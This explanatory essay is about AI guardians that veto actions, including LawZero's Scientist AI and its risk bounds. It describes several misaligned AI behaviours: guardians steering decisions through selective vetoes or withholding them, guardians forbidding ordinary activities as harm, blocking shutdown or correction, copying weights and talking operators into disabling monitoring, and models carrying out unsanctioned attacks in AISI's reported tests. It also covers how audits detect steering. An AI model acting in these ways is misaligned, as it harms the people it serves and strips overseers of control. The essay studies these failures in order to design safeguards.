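A strict veto also limits how much damage the AI can do. In the previous section's example, a person errs in 2% of actions and a guardian cuts the harmful actions that get through to 0.2%. If the guardian deliberately stopped blocking, the figure would return to 2%, which is no worse than having no guardian. A supervised doer has no such limit because it writes its own proposals. It can also look for harmful actions that its supervisor is unlikely to recognise, so supervisors may catch even fewer than they do in tests with planted commands.

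The argument is weaker for guardians that do more than veto. For example, a guardian that can swerve a car can also steer it into a wall. Even one that only blocks actions and explains why can mislead people through its explanations. A designer worried about its goals might therefore restrict it to a fixed list of reasons, but that would make it harder for people to work out whether a block was right.

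### Withholding a veto

The 2% ceiling assumes that people are as careful with the guardian as they would be without it. If they come to rely on it and err in 4% of actions instead, a guardian that stops blocking leaves them twice as badly off as having no guardian.

A guardian with the wrong goals could block 999 dangerous actions and allow the one that destroys a company's backups. Its record would be excellent until then. Testers can plant dangerous actions to check whether the guardian blocks them, but this works only if the guardian can't distinguish the tests from real work. For the worst harms, it is safer to keep a protection that doesn't depend on the guardian, such as an offline copy of the backups.

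### Five options and four vetoes

A guardian can also steer people by blocking selectively. Suppose a manager is choosing one of five suppliers to store a company's data. All five are safe, and the manager values suppliers A to E at 10, 9, 7, 4 and 1. The guardian favours E. When the manager proposes A, the guardian blocks it, citing a security weakness, and then finds reasons to block B, C and D. Only E is left, so the guardian has chosen the supplier using only its power to block.

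| Vetoes the guardian may use | Supplier the manager gets, at worst | Value to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 10 |
| 1 | B | 9 |
| 2 | C | 7 |
| 3 | D | 4 |
| 4 | E | 1 |

The guardian could use a fifth veto to leave the company with no supplier. Capping the number of vetoes would limit this power, but an honest guardian with two vetoes could not block three insecure suppliers. A better rule would send the decision to another reviewer after the second block, which would hinder an honest guardian only slightly.

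Auditors could catch a guardian that crudely steers people by blocking safe options. If a guardian wrongly blocks 0.4% of safe options and its errors are independent, it will block four safe options in a row about once in 4 billion tries. An auditor who found that four blocked options were all safe would have strong evidence that the guardian was biased or that the same flaw had affected all four decisions. But the auditor needs a way to judge the options without the guardian.

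Steering is harder to detect when it is spread over many decisions. A guardian that blocked E's rivals 2% of the time would needlessly block 20 proposals in 1,000 instead of 4, and nobody would notice unless they counted blocks by supplier. The auditor could also resubmit old proposals with the suppliers' names swapped. If the verdicts changed with the names, the guardian would be judging something other than security.

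### When everything counts as harm

In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots have a directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They forbid anything that might endanger anyone, and they operate on the brains of people who resist. The robots follow their directive faithfully, but their goal is wrong because they count the ordinary risks of living, and even unhappiness, as harm.

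Williamson's robots act on people as well as blocking what people do. An AI with only a veto could not operate on anyone, but it could still enforce their bans. American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles driven, so an AI that blocked any action with more than a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone would forbid drives of over 100 miles. If it treated a year's driving as one action, 14,000 miles would carry 140 times the permitted risk, and it would forbid driving altogether.

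A short list of specific harms protects people better than a general instruction to prevent harm. But whoever writes the list gains power over everyone the guardian watches. A government could define organising a protest as harm, and even an honest guardian would block it. AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who is developing a similar guardian, told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons".

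### Harmful compared with what?

Even a careful list needs a baseline, because an action is harmful only compared with what would have happened otherwise. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%.

Both treatments leave 80% of patients alive. With the first, half of the 40% it doesn't help recover anyway. But treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived, whereas half of the 20% killed by treatment 2 would have recovered without it. A guardian that looked only at survival rates could not choose between the two. Richens and colleagues instead measure harm as

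$$\text{harm} = \text{average of } \max(0,\; U_{\text{default}} - U_{\text{actual}})$$

where $U_{\text{actual}}$ is how well the patient does and $U_{\text{default}}$ is how well the same patient would have done under a default action. The maximum keeps benefits to some patients from cancelling harm to others. If survival counts as 1, death as 0 and the default is no treatment, treatment 1 has a harm of 0 and treatment 2 a harm of 0.1.

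Using a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced harm by 90% and benefit by only 2%. Nobody can observe how the same patient would have done without the drug, so calculating the harm requires a model of cause and effect, and a guardian with a bad model will get it wrong.

The choice of default determines whether an omission counts as harm. If a passer-by has no duty to help a patient, the natural default is no treatment, so leaving the patient untreated does no harm. But if clinical guidelines require a doctor to give treatment 1, that treatment is the default, and giving nothing is harmful.

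| Default | A guardian blocks a needed antibiotic | A doctor forgets to order it | A doctor picks a good drug instead of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | No harm | No harm | No harm |
| Standard care | Harm | Harm | No harm |
| The best possible treatment | Harm | Harm | Harm |

If the default is "no treatment", a guardian that blocks treatment does no harm by definition, however many patients go without medicine. If the default is "the best possible treatment", every imperfect choice is harmful, which leads to Williamson's world. Standard care is the most sensible of these defaults, but many activities have no agreed standard. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) offers a rival definition that also depends on a default, and accepts that reasonable people can disagree about which one to use.

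A guardian also has to distinguish harm from risk. Richens and colleagues imagine an AI assistant managing Alice's $80 investment, which has a highly uncertain return. The assistant could make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. An assistant that tries to reduce the variation in Alice's returns never makes this trade by itself, and may cancel the investment instead. It treats market losses as if it had caused them. A guardian with the same rule would block Alice from investing at all.

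### The off switch

A guardian must never block its own correction or shutdown. Even a guardian with good goals might do so unless its designers rule it out, because it could classify shutdown as a harmful action. In the earlier example, turning the guardian off raises the share of harmful actions that get through from 0.2% to 2%, so by that measure it is one of the most dangerous things a person can do.

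The safest way to enforce the rule is to give people a route that the guardian doesn't control, such as a physical switch or a separate system for updates. The exemption should also cover less direct ways of correcting the guardian. A guardian could leave the switch alone but block an engineer from reading its logs, or stop the company from buying a replacement. If harm is measured against a baseline where nothing happens, neither block would count as harmful.

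The exemption would also let a thief turn off the guardian before stealing anything. To prevent this, a simple separate system could require two authorised people to approve the shutdown. A car's guardian might have to finish a swerve before it shuts down, but its designers, not the guardian, should set the maximum delay in advance.

An AI that acts under human supervision needs the same rule and has more ways to break it. These include copying its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to an outside server and persuading operators to disable monitoring, both mentioned in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026).

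### Scientist AI

Limiting a guardian's power reduces the damage it can do if it has the wrong goals. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, hopes to build a guardian with no goals. Its proposed "Scientist AI" would estimate how likely statements are to be true, such as "this action will cause serious harm". Ordinary code around this predictor would block any action that adds too much risk, which makes the system an AI checker when the actions are another AI's.

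Two features of how LawZero's predictor is trained are meant to keep it from acquiring goals. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that the system learns to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it can explain human writing without imitating the writers' aims. Training also never rewards it for the consequences of its answers, because a predictor trained on approval might learn to flatter its users, and one trained on results might learn to influence them.

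To decide whether to block, the guardrail compares $p$, the chance of harm if the action goes ahead, with $p_0$, the chance if it doesn't. It blocks when

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \ge t$$

for some threshold $t$. This rule reacts to proportional changes in small risks. An action that raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.3% scores 1.1, while one that raises it from 10% to 12% scores only 0.2. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would block the first and allow the second, which adds ten times as much expected harm. Designers would therefore have to choose the threshold with the background risk in mind.

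The rule also treats blocking as the baseline, so it would not show the harm from blocking an urgent security patch. Bengio and colleagues say that the rule assumes blocking is the cautious choice, and that cases in which blocking is itself risky need separate analysis.

Their main argument is that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm through hidden goals. Such a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They prove that

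$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

where $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar accuracy, and $C$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

Nobody can calculate $R$ or $C$ directly. To show why $R$ might be tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine a chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with the guardrail wrongly approving 100 dangerous messages to each. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 occurring would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The illustration makes the danger look much too small, because one mistaken belief, such as "encouraging messages are safe", could cause all 10,000 errors. The danger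 depends on how rare such beliefs are, which the theorem doesn't establish.

The argument also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of larger agents built on the predictor. It addresses the risk that the AI would veto selectively or withhold vetoes because of its own hidden goals, but a bad definition of harm would still be a problem.

### A bound on the probability of harm

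An honest guardrail must still decide what to do when it doesn't know which theory of the world is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a guardrail that estimates risk under several theories, one of which is true. If the guardrail averages the estimates, the wrong theories may outweigh the right one. If it always uses the highest estimate, it can't underestimate the risk, but a single far-fetched theory can make it block everything.

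Their compromise is to follow the most pessimistic member whose theory is still plausible. The guardrail gives each theory a weight based on how plausible it was at first and how well it fits the data. It then ranks the theories by weight. A theory stays on the committee if it has at least a share $c$ of the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. The bound is

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \le \max_{\text{theories kept}} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory})$$

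It holds at every step with probability at least $1-\delta$ if $c$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's initial weight.

| Theory | Current weight | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 2% |
| C | 5% | 40% |

The weighted average is about 2.6%. With $c$ at 10%, the guardrail drops theory C and estimates the risk at no more than 2%. With $c$ at 1%, it keeps all three theories and the estimate rises to 40%. A guardrail that blocks actions with an estimated risk above 5% would allow the action in the first case and block it in the second.

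A strong guarantee requires a very small $c$. If the true theory began with a weight of 1% and the designers want 95% confidence, $c$ must be below 0.05%. Theory C would then keep its influence until its weight fell to about 1 in 2,000.

The bound assumes that the true theory is among those considered, that harm is a yes-or-no event, and that the system can calculate the weights. The true theory of a whole economy is unlikely to be among those considered. Bengio and colleagues hope that future versions will need only partial theories.

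They tested the idea on a simulated ten-lever gambling machine that exploded if a payout exceeded a limit. With a small $c$, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With a large $c$, it rarely intervened and explosions were common. With intermediate values, it performed about as well as averaging the theories. The test gives little reason to prefer the more complicated method, though a game with ten levers may be too simple to show its value.

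The experiment also shows why limiting the risk of each action is not enough. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, 25 actions have a 93% chance of causing at least one. An agent could also search for loopholes in the risk estimate. If each rewording of a harmful proposal had an independent 1% chance of getting past the guardrail, an agent that tried 100 versions would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

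Sensors and records are another weak point. A theory that tracks whether harm occurred and one that tracks whether the log recorded harm make identical predictions until someone tampers with the log. A cautious guardrail can keep both theories and block the first attempt at tampering, but only if tampering counts as harm under the true theory.

### What LawZero has built

LawZero is well funded but has little evidence for its approach so far. It began in June 2025 with philanthropic funding and has since received C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). It published the argument about disinterested predictors in July 2026, and LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the core components at scale.

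The July paper specifies what the step separating claims from facts must achieve, but doesn't provide a finished algorithm for it. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' models.

Podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, says critics doubt that the approach would be as technically solid in practice as in theory and think it may arrive too late to matter. Both worries are reasonable. Leading companies already use ordinary language models as checkers, and an unfinished alternative can't replace them.

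### One model as actor and judge

Until something like Scientist AI exists, a developer may be tempted to use one model both to act and to check the actions. AISI published relevant evidence in October 2026 in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, for which researchers replayed the situation in which Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful.

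A model might label an attack harmful when someone asks about it separately, yet carry out the same attack while pursuing a task. If so, a second copy of the model could be a useful judge of the first copy's actions, but developers couldn't rely on the first copy's own ability to tell right from wrong. They would need something outside that copy that could stop the attack.

How much a second copy of the model would help as a judge depends on whether it recognizes harm in the situations where the first copy attacks. Suppose a model attacks in 20 of 100 situations and, when asked separately, calls the attack harmful in 80 of the 100. If its attacks and its judgments are unrelated, the judge will let about 4 attacks through. If the model attacks in exactly the 20 situations where it doesn't call the attack harmful, the judge will let all 20 through.

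The judge also needs accurate facts. In a review of several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. If the judge reads only the actor's summary, it may repeat that mistake and approve an attack on a real system that it believes is simulated. The judge should see the original evidence, though a judge built on the same model could misread that too.

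A model may also judge actions differently when it can veto them than when it is only answering a researcher's question. A veto can stop a task from succeeding, so a model that puts too much weight on finishing tasks might judge more leniently when it has one. Developers could measure this by comparing the model's verdicts with and without the power to block, although the model may still behave better in a test than in deployment.

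A judge from another company would probably share fewer of the actor's blind spots, but its judgement might not be better. AISI found in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### How capable must a guardian be?

A guardian that can foresee subtle harms may need to be as capable as a doer. Some checks are easy, such as recognising a password or enforcing a spending limit. But suppose an agent proposes a change to a power grid's software that is harmless today but will cause a blackout when combined with another change in six months. To block it for the right reason, the guardian must work out, as the agent did, that the two changes together will cause a blackout.

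LawZero appears to accept this. Its ultimate goal is to train guardrails at least as capable as the models they monitor, according to Weights & Biases' *Yoshua Bengio launches a non-profit 'LawZero'*.

Such a guardian would be dangerous if a malicious person controlled it, even if it had no goals. A short program could list 1,000 possible actions, ask the guardian which was most likely to cause a blackout, and carry out that one. Bengio told Wiblin he believes that the honest predictor can become a capable agent, though without losing its safety guarantees. Whether a highly capable guardian acts as an agent then depends mainly on what its owners connect it to, so they would have to protect its weights as carefully as those of any other powerful model.

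A guardian less capable than the AI agent it watches could block every plan it doesn't understand. If it couldn't follow 30% of the agent's plans, it would block 30% of the agent's work, and its owner would probably loosen the rule. This problem is much smaller when the guardian watches a person, because other people can understand most human mistakes. That guardian can stay fairly simple, while one that watches an AI has to become more capable whenever the AI does.
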